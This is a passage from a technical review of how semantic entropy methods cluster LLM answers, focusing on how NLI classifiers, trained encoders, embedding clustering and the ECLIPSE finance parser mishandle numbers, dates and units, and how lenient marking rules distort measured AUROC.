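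The researchers' appendix is good evidence that these faults occur in practice. But the researchers report no error rates for the faults and no results without the repairs, so the appendix can't show how much the faults change the entropy or the AUROC.

### How the marking rules treat dates

The usual rules for marking answers right or wrong are also unreliable for dates. This pipeline counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer word for word, scores above 90 on a character-based match, or has a word-overlap F1 above 0.5.

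A common character-based score is 100 × 2L / (a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two strings and L is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both. "20 December 1988" and "20 December 1989" have 16 characters each and share 15, so they score 100 × 30/32 = 93.75. They also share two of their three words, which gives an F1 of 0.67, so the wrong date passes both tests.

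| Reference | Answer | Word F1 | Character score | Verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 1988 | 20 December 1989 | 0.67 | 93.75 | Right | Wrong |
| 20 December 1988 | 19 December 1988 | 0.67 | 87.5 | Right | Wrong |
| December 1988 | December 1989 | 0.50 | 92.3 | Right | Wrong |
| 1988 | 1989 | 0 | 75 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 20 December 1988 | 20/12/1988 | 0 | 46.2 | Wrong | Right |
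| 20 | twenty | 0 | 0 | Wrong | Right |

The character scores in the table use the simple formula above. The researchers don't say which formula they chose, and the software library they used also offers others. The choice doesn't affect the F1 scores, which are enough on their own for the wrong dates in the first two rows to be accepted.

Word overlap catches a wrong year when the answer is only a year, because the two answers share no words, but it can miss the error in a full sentence. "The bridge opened in 1989" has an F1 of 0.75 against "The bridge opened in 1988", even after the usual removal of "the". Kuhn and colleagues used a more lenient rule, which counts an answer as correct if the longest shared sequence of words gives a score above 0.3. Under this rule, "3 May 1989" passes against "20 May 1988" with a score of 0.33 because the months match.

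The complaint about full dates and bare years applies mainly to pipelines that use F1 alone. "20 December 1988" has an F1 of 0.5 against "1988", which just misses the cut-off, but it would already have passed the first test here because it contains "1988". However, if the program runs that test by searching for the reference as a plain string, it will also mark the answer "1988" correct when the reference is "8" or "19".

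The field-by-field date check would remove most of these errors if it replaced the other tests. If the program still runs the other tests and accepts any answer that passes at least one, it will accept "20 December 1989" because of its F1 score. The researchers don't specify in the paper which approach they used.

Full dates are probably a small share of trivia answers, so misjudging them does limited damage to overall marking. Kuhn and colleagues marked 200 answers from each dataset by hand, and their automatic rule matched these marks on 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers. In the temperature study, word-based marking and marking by the NLI classifier agreed on 91% of TriviaQA answers. This is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a wrong date that both methods accept counts as agreement.

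### Errors in both clusters and labels

Marking errors that have nothing to do with the uncertainty score pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers marked right that are actually wrong, and b the share of answers marked wrong that are actually right. Then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5)

If a and b are each 5%, a true AUROC of 0.83 would be measured as about 0.80. Date errors don't follow this formula, because the marking rule and the classifier can both misjudge the same slightly wrong date.

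Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets half of them right. Entropy is high for 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 10 of the 50 right ones, and low for the rest. The AUROC is 0.80, counting ties as half. Ten of the high-entropy wrong answers are full dates, and the model's samples for each of those questions are spread over neighbouring days. The table shows the evaluation results if the pipeline mishandled those ten questions.

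| Error on the ten date questions | Measured accuracy | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.80 |
| The classifier merges neighbouring days | 50% | 0.70 |
| The marking rule accepts neighbouring days | 60% | 0.71 |
| Both | 60% | 0.79 |

When both the clusters and the marking rule are wrong, the AUROC looks almost right, even though the pipeline has misjudged all ten questions twice. A researcher who repaired only the clusters would see the AUROC fall from 0.79 to 0.71 and might conclude that the repair had made the uncertainty score worse. The clusters and the marking rule therefore need repairing together.

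Clustering errors can also affect accuracy scores through the way the pipeline chooses a final answer. It takes the cluster in which the model has most confidence, draws up to four answers from it at random, and counts the question as correct if any of them is right. This is harmless if all the answers in the cluster mean the same thing. But suppose the reference is 19 December 1988, and the ten samples give 20 December five times, 19 December three times and 18 December twice. With correct clusters, the largest contains only 20 December, and the model is marked wrong. If the classifier merges all three days, a draw of four contains at least one "19 December" with probability 1 − C(7,4)/C(10,4), or 83%. The evaluation would usually record a correct answer given with full confidence, even if the marking rule requires the exact day.

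False splits are harmful when the model is right, because they make it look uncertain. On CoQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.27 clusters per question when the model was right and 1.77 when it was wrong. One false split turns a single cluster into two, more than the average for a wrong answer.

Some newer methods magnify this error. Ten samples often miss some of the answers a model could give, so their entropy tends to be too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* corrects for this by estimating the total number of meanings, including those the sample missed. One of its estimates multiplies the number of clusters k by n/(n − f), where n is the number of answers and f is the number of clusters that contain only one answer. Suppose ten answers all give the same date, seven in one format and three in formats of their own. The estimate should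 be 1. If the classifier splits the answers by format, k is 4 and f is 3, so the estimate is 4 × 10/7, or about 5.7. The paper takes the clusters as given, but notes that false splits can raise the entropy.

### Why NLI classifiers misread quantities

NLI classifiers had trouble with numbers before semantic entropy was introduced. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) tested nine published classifiers on NLI problems that require reasoning about quantities. On average, they did no better than always choosing the most common label. The researchers built a simple system that extracted the quantities and compared them by explicit rules. It beat the best classifier on the numerical tests but did worse on the verbal ones.

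Those classifiers are older than the DeBERTa models that people now use for clustering, but the DeBERTa-large classifier that Thukral and colleagues tested also did badly on dates. This is probably because a training pair can contain a date that doesn't affect the pair's label. If the rest of the sentence usually determines the label, a classifier can do well in training without relying much on the exact value.

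Comparing "20th December 1988" with "19/12/1988" also takes several steps. The classifier has to match 12 to December, identify which number is the day, and detect that the days differ. The month and year agree, so a classifier that relies on general agreement would probably output entailment. Matching "20" with "twenty" takes only one step, but they share no characters, so the classifier must have learned that they are equivalent.

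Counting is even harder for similarity measures. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* gives an example from CoQA, where the question is how many students became heroes. One answer is "These three became heroes" and another lists three names. Their similarity is 0.015, which is the average of the probabilities that each answer entails the other, so neither probability can be above 0.03.

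The answers are not strictly equivalent, because "three" does not give the names. The list does imply that there were three heroes, but the classifier did not detect entailment in that direction either. This may be partly because the similarity formula uses only the two answers, and without the question, nothing in a list of names indicates that they are heroes. Both answers agree on "how many", so any method that puts them in separate clusters will overstate the model's uncertainty about the number.

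### What human checks of the clusters found

Neither of the original semantic entropy papers describes a special step for numbers or dates. Kuhn and colleagues passed the answers to the classifier as the model wrote them. Farquhar and colleagues included SVAMP, a set of elementary maths word problems, so many of the answers depended on a number. Their average AUROC combines SVAMP with four other datasets, so it doesn't show how well the method handles numbers. They chose GPT-3.5 to compare answers because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. In the BSkyB example, though, the simpler entropy that ignores meaning did better and correctly indicated that the model was confident.

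Three groups of researchers have compared automatic clusters with human judgement. For POTATO, the dataset in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size*, one person sorted 100 answers to each of 131 questions. Each question has several correct answers; one, for example, asks for the name of a continent. The Natural Questions figure comes from the temperature study.

| Answers checked | Comparison method | Size of check | Agreement |
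|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | DeBERTa-large | 300 samples | 92.7% |
| CoQA | DeBERTa-large | 300 samples | 95.3% |
| CoQA, temperature 1.5 | DeBERTa-large | 100 comparisons | 61% |
| POTATO, answers with several meanings | DeBERTa-v3 | Up to 131 questions | 85% |
| POTATO, answers with several meanings | GPT-4o-mini | Up to 131 questions | 84% |
| POTATO, answers with one meaning | DeBERTa-v3 | Up to 131 questions | 89% |
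| POTATO, answers with one meaning | GPT-4o-mini | Up to 131 questions | 80% |
| Natural Questions | DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge | 100 questions | 94% |

When all the answers to a POTATO question have the same meaning, any pair of answers that a method separates is a false split. On average, the NLI classifier wrongly separated 11% of these pairs and GPT-4o-mini 20%, so a prompted language model isn't automatically the safer choice. Clustering by embedding distance was more sensitive to its settings. For questions with several meanings, one clustering method agreed with the human rater on 82% of pairs at its strictest cut-off and 66% at its loosest.

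None of these figures separates numeric answers from the rest. The Natural Questions check comes closest to being useful. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found numbers in 28% of the NQ-open data, so a sample of 100 questions should include about 28 with numbers. Most errors in that check were false splits between different ways of refusing to answer, such as saying "I am not sure" at different lengths. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on 28 numeric questions, its true error rate on such questions could still be around 10%.

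In that check, people reviewed verdicts that Claude 4.5 had already given on the clusters, which may have made them more inclined to agree. The paper also doesn't say whether the answers had already been converted to digits and ISO dates. If they had, the 94% describes only the repaired pipeline and is not evidence about the original fault.

The temperature may matter even more. The 61% in the table comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who found that at a temperature of 1.5 many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage. In the temperature study, the best settings ranged from 1.00 to 2.41, and the highest were for Natural Questions. Its models were trained to follow instructions, unlike Kuhn and colleagues' older models, so their answers probably stay coherent at higher temperatures. But the check of 100 questions has no reported temperature, and high agreement at a low temperature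 would be weak support for clusters at 2.41.

### Extracting the answer before clustering

Many false splits arise because the classifier compares more text than the answer itself. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested whether semantic entropy can show when a system should pass a question from a small model to a larger one. In one of the faults they logged and had to fix, several samples correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added invented details about its region or history. A short answer doesn't entail those extra claims, so bidirectional entailment failed. The entropy reached its maximum even though almost all the samples agreed on the city.

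The same thing would happen with "1988" and "1988, after two years of delays". To avoid this, Pishehvar and colleagues extract a short answer from each sample and cluster only that. Their program takes a number if the task calls for one and the last sentence otherwise. The temperature study also trims its answers, and its prompts include worked examples that encourage the model to give only the answer.

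Pishehvar and colleagues also had to change how they presented the question. They had placed each answer in a template that labelled the question and the answer, to give short replies context. The template lowered the entailment probabilities so much that even nearly identical answers ended up in different clusters. They attribute this to the unfamiliar format, since their classifier was trained on ordinary sentences from MultiNLI, and they now leave the template out by default. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* also leaves out the question when it uses an NLI classifier.

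Kuhn and colleagues included the question without such labels, and their clusters agreed well with human judgement, so the problem may come from the template rather than the question. Leaving the question out also removes the only clue to how much detail an answer needs.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, suggest that an NLI classifier can cluster extracted numbers reasonably well. Semantic entropy predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871 on 250 problems and 0.863 on another 150. The researchers seem to have marked these answers by exact match, so a lenient marking rule probably didn't inflate the scores. However, they didn't compare the classifier with a program that counts equal numbers, which would need less compute and could not confuse 18 with 19.

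A high AUROC is also weak evidence that the clusters are right. On a synthetic arithmetic test, semantic entropy scored 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations in the question scored 0.839 and 0.830, without using the answers at all. A score can therefore predict arithmetic mistakes just by tracking how difficult the questions are.

Answers like the list of heroes don't state a number that could be extracted. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* uses a second language model to write out the factual claims in each answer that are relevant to the question. The NLI classifier then compares the claims. This raised the average similarity between answers from 0.18 to 0.33 on NQ-open and from 0.52 to 0.61 on TriviaQA. The increase could come from repaired false splits, new false merges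 or both, and the paper has no human labels to distinguish these. The paper also combines the new similarities with the original ones because the second model can misread an answer.

Extraction by rule can go wrong too. A program that takes the last number from "It opened in 1988, two years after work began in 1986" gets the wrong year. One that keeps only the number treats "5 metres" and "5 feet" as the same answer. Extraction also discards evidence from the rest of the response. The invented details about Canberra were a sign that the model was making things up, but an entropy based only on the city's name doesn't reflect those details.

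## An encoder trained to recognise the same fact

Converting numbers to digits and extracting short answers both work around an NLI classifier's weaknesses. Hoche and colleagues instead replaced the classifier with a text encoder they trained to judge whether two answers to a question state the same fact. The encoder improved almost every uncertainty method they combined it with, but they didn't measure how well it handles numbers, dates or places.

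### Four tests of ready-made measures

The researchers first tested existing comparison functions on answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to NQ-open questions. In one test, the model rewrote a correct answer so that only the key fact changed. For example, Charles Darwin became Alfred Wallace in a sentence about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Another test paired right and wrong answers that ended in the same four words. The other two tests paired equivalent answers. One used the shortest and longest right answers to a question, and the other used a full-sentence answer and the bare reference answer.

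| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Ready-made measure | Its average score | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, key fact changed | No | Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Different fact, same ending | No | Cosine similarity of Llama's internal states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest right answer | Yes | NLI entailment probability | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference | Yes | NLI entailment probability | 0.27 | 0.57 |

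Each average covers 1,000 pairs, except the one for pairs with the same ending, which only 491 questions produced. The trained encoder had an advantage because its training answers came from the same model and collection of questions.

The sentence encoder in the first row, sentence-t5-large, gave the equivalent pairs in the last row an average score of only 0.36. It therefore scored contradictory answers in similar wording far above matching answers in different wording, and no cut-off can correct that. Training put the two groups in the right order, but their averages, 0.45 for contradictory answers and 0.57 for matching ones, are so close that a cut-off of 0.5 would probably still misclassify many pairs.

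The NLI scores average the entailment probabilities in both directions. A long answer often adds facts that the short one doesn't entail, so even a perfect classifier would average only about 0.5 on such pairs. An average of 0.29 means that the classifier also often failed to recognise that the long answer entails the short one.

### Training on a model's own right and wrong answers

Nobody had to label pairs of answers as equivalent or different. Hoche and colleagues derived that information from whether each answer was right:

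1. Sample ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 NQ-open questions.
2. Have a larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, compare each answer with the reference and label it right or wrong.
3. Keep the 1,720 questions that have at least two right answers and one wrong one.
4. Draw three answers to each question: a right answer as the anchor, another right answer as the positive, and a wrong answer as the negative.
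5. Train the encoder to place the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative.

The encoder starts as sentence-t5-large. It takes the question followed by one answer as input and produces a vector. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of their vectors. Because the encoder runs once per answer rather than once per pair of answers, the comparison step took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds with an NLI classifier.

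For an anchor a, a positive p and a negative n, the triplet loss is:

L = max(0, cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2)

The 0.2 is the margin by which the positive has to be closer to the anchor than the negative is. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, the anchor is "1988", the positive is "It opened in 1988" and the negative is "1989". If the untrained encoder gives the negative a cosine of 0.90 and the positive 0.70, the loss is 0.90 − 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.40. If training changes the cosines to 0.60 and 0.85, the same sum gives −0.05, so the loss is 0 and this triplet has no further effect.

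The loss depends only on the difference between the two cosines. Cosines of 0.70 and 0.95 would also give a loss of 0, but a cut-off of 0.5 would then put "1988" and "1989" in one cluster. Hoche and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for semantic entropy and also tried others on the discrete version, whose AUROC was 0.656 at 0.3, 0.724 at 0.5 and 0.751 at 0.7, the strictest they tried. This suggests that the encoder still causes a good number of false merges at 0.5.

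The choice of negatives had a large effect on AUROC, measured with an aggregator that takes the entropy of the eigenvalues of the cosine matrix. AUROC was 0.679 with the untrained encoder and fell to 0.650 after training on positives alone. It rose to 0.705 after training with negatives from other questions, and to 0.759 with wrong answers to the same question. A wrong answer to the same question has the same topic and often the same wording, so the encoder has to learn from the fact itself.

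This is promising for numbers, because a wrong answer to a question about a year is usually another year. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus reported that 28% of NQ-open questions involve numbers. If the same share holds for the 1,720 questions, the encoder was trained on about 480 that involve numbers. But the wrong years may have been decades off, which would do little to train the encoder to tell neighbouring years apart.

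Every triplet has a correct answer as its anchor, so the encoder never learns from a comparison of two wrong answers. It seems to recognise a repeated mistake, since it gave a similarity of 0.98 to two sentences that both name Madrid as the capital of France. The researchers don't test whether it can distinguish two different mistakes. If a bridge opened in 1988 and a model guesses 1989, 1990 and 1991, the entropy depends entirely on comparisons between different wrong answers.

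### Results and declines

Hoche and colleagues tested the encoder on six models that were not used in its training. Three language models each answered questions from HotpotQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and three vision-language models each answered three sets of questions about images. The table gives the average AUROC over all 18 combinations of model and dataset.

| Uncertainty method | Original | With the trained encoder |
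|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel language entropy, Matérn kernel | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Eigenvalue entropy, internal states | 0.635 | 0.759 |
| Eigenvalue entropy, sentence embeddings | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Token entropy | 0.640 | 0.678 |

Seven methods on 18 combinations make 126 comparisons, and the encoder improved the result in 120 of them. The comparisons are not all independent, because the two versions of semantic entropy are nearly the same method and both versions of eigenvalue entropy have the same replacement.

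Three of the six declines are in token entropy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Token entropy averages the model's uncertainty at each token of a single answer. The researchers used the encoder to give more weight to tokens that matter to the answer. This lowered the AUROC from 0.785 to 0.730 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.725 to 0.679 for Mistral-7B and from 0.704 to 0.688 for Phi-3.5-mini. Only Mistral's decline is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. Perhaps a model's uncertainty about the intermediate facts is also informative on HotpotQA. The other three declines are in kernel language entropy on AdVQA, a set of difficult questions about images, and range from 0.007 to 0.028.

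The weighting seems to work as intended. In 232 correct TriviaQA answers, the token with the most weight was part of the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a randomly chosen token. But an encoder can give the year in a sentence the most weight and still produce similar vectors for "1988" and "1989".

Two datasets account for about 70% of semantic entropy's average gain in AUROC. AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and from 0.488 to 0.719 on WebQuestions, so the original method was close to chance on both. The 0.577 is unusually low for TriviaQA, where Kuhn and colleagues had measured 0.828 with older models. The score was probably low because Hoche and colleagues placed no limit on the length or form of answers, and an NLI classifier tends to put long answers that agree into separate clusters. Asking for short answers, or extracting them before clustering, might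 have produced much of the same gain without a new encoder, but Hoche and colleagues didn't test this.

Including the question in the encoder's input helped only a little. Training and testing the encoder on answers alone lowered the AUROC of eigenvalue entropy from 0.759 to 0.742. The drop was smallest on HotpotQA (0.006) and largest on AdVQA (0.026). The drop might be larger for dates and places, where the right level of detail depends on the question.

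### Numbers, dates and the LLM labels

Neither the main results nor the appendices separate numbers, dates or places from other answers, so we can't tell whether any of the gain came from them. Some of the 1,000 rewritten answers in the first diagnostic test presumably had a changed year or quantity, but the average of 0.45 doesn't show how the encoder scored those.

The labels could also teach the encoder mistakes about such answers. The method treats all right answers to a question as having the same meaning. Suppose the reference is "1998" and the labelling model accepts both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". The encoder then learns to treat two different dates as equivalent. It learns the same about "Los Angeles" and "San Diego" if the reference is "California" and the labelling model accepts any city in the state. If the labelling model wrongly accepts "1989" for "1988", the encoder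 learns to treat a wrong year as equivalent to the right one.

Hoche and colleagues used a second language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to mark the answers in the evaluation so that the training and test labels would not depend on each other. This keeps one model's quirks from affecting both sets of labels, but both models could be too lenient about dates, and the evaluation would then reward the encoder for false merges. They also tried marking all 20 samples and taking the majority label instead of marking one answer. The gain was similar, with semantic entropy's score rising from 0.626 to 0.761, but the same model did the marking, so this doesn't test its accuracy. They report no human check of the labels.

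*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) supports clustering by a language model with a reported accuracy of about 94% on short factual answers. That figure appears to come from the temperature study's check of 100 Natural Questions, in which a DeBERTa classifier formed the clusters. If so, it does not measure the accuracy of LLM labels.

### Clustering SimCSE embeddings

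An existing sentence encoder may be enough to replace the NLI classifier for short answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) uses SimCSE, an encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, to embed each answer together with the question. It then groups the embeddings by k-medoids clustering, which picks K answers as centres and assigns every other answer to the nearest one.

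The program tries between 2 and 10 clusters and rejects any result in which a cluster is too spread out. Among the rest, it favours those with a low Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters with the distance between them. It stops adding clusters when another would bring little improvement.

The method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its average was 0.791, compared with 0.786 for semantic entropy with DeBERTa, but each result had an uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.04. Raveendran and colleagues also tuned two settings to maximise AUROC for each combination, and semantic entropy has no comparable settings. The results support the claim that embeddings can replace the classifier without much loss, but not that they do better.

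The researchers list dates and numerical values among the answers they have in mind, but they don't test pairs of nearly equal values. Their closest test is SVAMP, a set of maths word problems, where the method did slightly worse than semantic entropy for three of the four models, with an average of 0.820 against 0.827. On the other four datasets it did slightly better, with 0.784 against 0.776. Both differences are too small to be conclusive, but a weakness with numbers would not be surprising, since encoders related to SimCSE scored close to chance on EmbedNum-1K.

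How well SimCSE represents numbers may not matter when the samples contain only a few different strings. The method allows a single cluster only if all the embeddings are practically identical. Otherwise, the smallest allowed K is 2, so if every answer is either "1988" or "1989", each year gets its own cluster. With three different strings, giving each its own cluster produces a Davies–Bouldin index of 0, the best possible value. In these cases, the method works like exact match, so it keeps neighbouring years apart but also always splits "20" from "twenty".

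### How much the comparison function matters

Hoche and colleagues call the comparison function the main bottleneck in semantic uncertainty methods. They cite Farquhar and colleagues as finding that swapping one ready-made function for another changes little.

Farquhar and colleagues switched from GPT-3.5 to DeBERTa for biographies because DeBERTa gave a higher AUROC on their training data. In a blog post about the work, they describe a case in which the method wrongly merged "brain" and "central nervous system" as answers to what encephalitis inflames. They strongly recommend checking examples before using the method in practice, though they generally found that comparing answers is much easier for a language model than answering the question.

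Other experiments have found both small and large differences. *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) compares a small DeBERTa classifier with the much larger Qwen-7B on questions about images. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaces exact match with a small NLI cross-encoder on TriviaQA and NQ-open. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tests semantic entropy on function calls, which are structured commands that a model sends to other software.

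| Source | Answers | Change of comparison function | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* | Image questions, VQAv2 | DeBERTa-small to Qwen-7B | 0.745 to 0.765 |
| *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* | Image questions, OKVQA | DeBERTa-small to Qwen-7B | 0.775 to 0.786 |
| *Anchor and Check* | Short factual answers | Exact match to NLI | Down by 0.011 to 0.026 |
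| Raveendran and colleagues | Short answers | NLI to SimCSE clusters | 0.786 to 0.791 |
| *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* | Function calls | Exact match to NLI | 0.75 to 0.60 |
| Hoche and colleagues | Answers of any length | NLI to trained encoder | 0.610 to 0.726 |

The form of the answers explains much of the disagreement. Short answers often repeat the same string, so even exact match groups most of them correctly. Function calls are equivalent only if they call the same functions with equivalent arguments, and an NLI classifier isn't trained to check that. The function-calling result comes from one model and one set of tasks, but arguments are often exact values, so NLI classifiers may also misjudge numbers and dates in other answers.

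The aggregator also matters more than the word "bottleneck" implies. In Hoche and colleagues' experiments, switching from semantic entropy to kernel language entropy raised the AUROC from 0.610 to 0.682 with the same NLI classifier. Part of that gain may come from using the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no outputs. With the trained encoder, switching from semantic entropy to eigenvalue entropy still raised the AUROC from 0.726 to 0.759.

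Clusters can be poor even when AUROC changes little. *Anchor and Check* audited 200 pairs merged by the NLI cross-encoder and found that 8% were clearly wrong, although AUROC had fallen by less than three points.

A large improvement on one type of answer may change the overall AUROC only slightly. Suppose 5% of the questions a model gets right and 5% of those it gets wrong ask for a date. The AUROC is computed from pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and about 10% of these pairs (1 − 0.95²) would involve a date question. If a better comparison function raised the share of those date pairs in the right order from 60% to 80%, the overall AUROC would rise by only about 0.02. Researchers describe differences of about this size as slight.

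## Clustering financial answers by parsed values

A program can do without a classifier and compare the facts in two answers directly. Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, takes this approach in ECLIPSE, a detector that estimates whether a passage supports a model's answer to a question about a company. ECLIPSE samples ten answers to each question and clusters them by these steps:

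1. Extract the names of companies, people and places, and every number with its unit.
2. Combine them into triples of entity, attribute and value. "Microsoft's revenue increased to $211B" gives (Microsoft, revenue, 211B).
3. Round every number to three significant figures.
4. Look for keywords that indicate an increase, a decrease or no change.
5. Put two answers in the same cluster if their entities overlap by more than 50%, all their numbers agree within 1%, and their directions match.

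Under this rule, revenues of $81.8 billion and $94.2 billion end up in separate clusters no matter how similar the sentences around them are.

The entity condition is less reliable. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared entities divided by the number that appear in either answer. If two answers each name four entities and differ in one, they share three out of five and pass, even if they differ on the chief executive the question asked about. If one answer names only Microsoft and the other also names its chief executive, the overlap is exactly 50% and they fail. Step 5 doesn't use the attribute from step 2, so a revenue of $20 billion would match a profit of $20 billion at the same company.

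The rounding in step 3 can also widen the effective tolerance. For example, 1,006 and 1,024 differ by 1.8%, but they round to 1,010 and 1,020, which agree within 1%.

### The 92% reduction

In the paper's subtitle, Singha reports a 92% cut in the hallucination rate. Singha took 100 questions from company filings and earnings calls, each with a supporting passage and an answer, and made a false version of every answer. About 35% of the false versions contain a wrong number, 25% a swapped name, 25% a reversed claim such as "decreased" for "increased", and 15% an invented fact. GPT-3.5-turbo generated the sampled answers and the token probabilities. A logistic regression combined seven features, including the entropy of the clusters. Most of the others depend on the probability the model assigns to the answer with and without the passage.

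The baseline uses only the entropy. Each method accepts the answers it ranks as safest and rejects the rest. The counts in the table follow from the reported percentages.

| Share accepted | Answers accepted | False answers, ECLIPSE | False answers, entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 2 (3.3%) | 26 (43.3%) |
| 90% | 180 | 80 (44.4%) | 92 (51.1%) |

The 92% reduction is from 26 false answers to 2, when only 30% of the answers are accepted. When 90% are accepted, the reduction is 13%. This is the largest reduction any detector could have achieved at that rate, because half of the 200 answers are false and rejecting 20 leaves at least 80 false ones.

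The entropy baseline's AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, doesn't show that the clusters are bad. ECLIPSE computes the entropy from newly sampled answers, not from the answer it is judging. The true and false versions of an answer seem to share the same question and passage, so even with perfect clusters their entropy should be the same apart from sampling noise. This also makes the baseline too weak for the 92% figure to mean much.

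Singha didn't test the clustering rule in any other way, such as against human judgement or an NLI classifier. The wrong numbers in the dataset are off by 10% to 50%, so they wouldn't have tested the 1% limit.

The parser may have contributed more through a different feature, which measures how much the passage raises the probability of the answer. ECLIPSE multiplies that increase by 1 if none of the answer's facts contradict the passage, 0.5 if some do and 0 if all do. Adding this feature raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68, and the remaining features raised it to 0.89. Singha warns that the contradiction check closely matches the way the false answers were constructed, which may inflate the result. The detector also depends heavily on token probabilities. In a test with Claude 3 Haiku, which doesn't provide them, the detector used estimates and reached an AUROC of only 0.59.

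### Why a tolerance doesn't define clusters

Nikitin and colleagues define semantic clusters as the classes of an equivalence relation. Every answer must match itself, matching must work in both directions, and matching must be transitive, so that if A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. A 1% tolerance is not transitive, because 500 and 504 differ by 0.8%, and so do 504 and 508, but 500 and 508 differ by 1.6%. Step 5 would have to put 504 in the same cluster as both 500 and 508 while keeping those two in separate clusters, which is impossible. Singha doesn't explain how the program resolves such cases.

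If the clustering method compares each new answer with the first member of each cluster, as semantic entropy usually does, the result depends on the order of the answers. When 504 comes first, 500 and 508 both join its cluster and the entropy is 0. When 500 or 508 comes first, there are two clusters and the entropy is 0.64. *Propaganda AI* (2025) clusters answers one after another and justifies this by assuming that equivalence is transitive. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) adds each answer to the first cluster whose representative has a similar enough embedding, measured by cosine similarity, so its clusters can also depend on the order.

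*HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, avoids the dependence on order by merging all answers linked by a chain of matches. With a 1% tolerance, this can merge answers that differ by much more than 1%. If the ten answers are 500, 504, 508 and so on up to 536, each is within 1% of the next, so they all join one cluster and the entropy is 0, although the model gave ten different numbers that span 7%.

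Another option is to cluster the answers in a fixed order. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) always starts with the answer it is assessing, so the first cluster forms around the answer the user will see. *Anchor and Check* compares a few other answers with one anchor answer, so a wrong match affects the comparison only if it involves the anchor. A score such as the share of samples within 1% of the anchor doesn't need transitivity.

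A program could also drop the tolerance and match numbers only if they are equal after rounding. This rule is transitive, but it separates some close values and merges others that are further apart. At three significant figures, 1,004 and 1,006 become different while 1,006 and 1,014 become equal. Any transitive rule that divides positive numbers into clusters has such boundaries, because a rule that merged every pair within 1% would eventually connect them all through small steps.

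The right tolerance also depends on what the number means. Singha doesn't mention an exception for years. Rounding to three significant figures turns every year from 1986 to 1994 into 1990, so 1988 and 1989 are equal before the program applies the tolerance. Since 1990 and 2000 differ by only 0.5%, 1988 also matches 2000. Two answers that report the same revenue for different fiscal years would therefore share a cluster.

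For small counts, the same rule amounts to requiring an exact match, because 22 and 23 differ by more than 4%. It would also treat growth rates of 4.2% and 4.3% as different answers, although someone who asked roughly how fast a company grew would probably accept either.

### Units, currencies, ranges and failed parsing

ECLIPSE extracts units, but the published rule does not convert them. If the program compares only the numbers, "$1.2 million" matches "$1.2 billion". If it also requires the same unit, "$1.2 billion" and "$1,200 million" end up in separate clusters. Converting every amount to single dollars would solve both problems.

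Currencies are harder because exchange rates change. A rate from the wrong week can easily shift a converted amount by more than 1%. If the question asks what a company reported, treating amounts in different currencies as different answers is safer unless the passage gives both amounts.

Earnings forecasts are often ranges. "Between $80 billion and $85 billion" contains two numbers, neither within 1% of $82 billion, so the rule would put the range and $82 billion in different clusters even though the range includes that value. A parser could store the range as an interval and check whether the value falls inside it, but the question determines whether a range and a single value count as the same answer. The rule also doesn't specify how to pair the numbers when one answer has more than the other, for example because it adds the fiscal year.

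The direction check leaves a similar gap when only one answer states a direction. "Revenue increased to $211 billion" and "Revenue was $211 billion" give the same amount, but the rule, read strictly, separates them because it requires both answers to report an increase or both to report a decrease.

If the parser finds neither a number nor an entity in an answer, ECLIPSE falls back on case-insensitive exact string matching. Singha expects this to be rare in finance. A partial failure could do more harm. If the parser doesn't recognise number words, it extracts only the entity Microsoft from both "Microsoft earned eleven billion dollars" and "Microsoft earned twelve billion dollars", so ECLIPSE could put the two answers in the same cluster. A safer program would treat an answer as unparsed if the question calls for a number and the parser finds none.

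### Clustering by written rules

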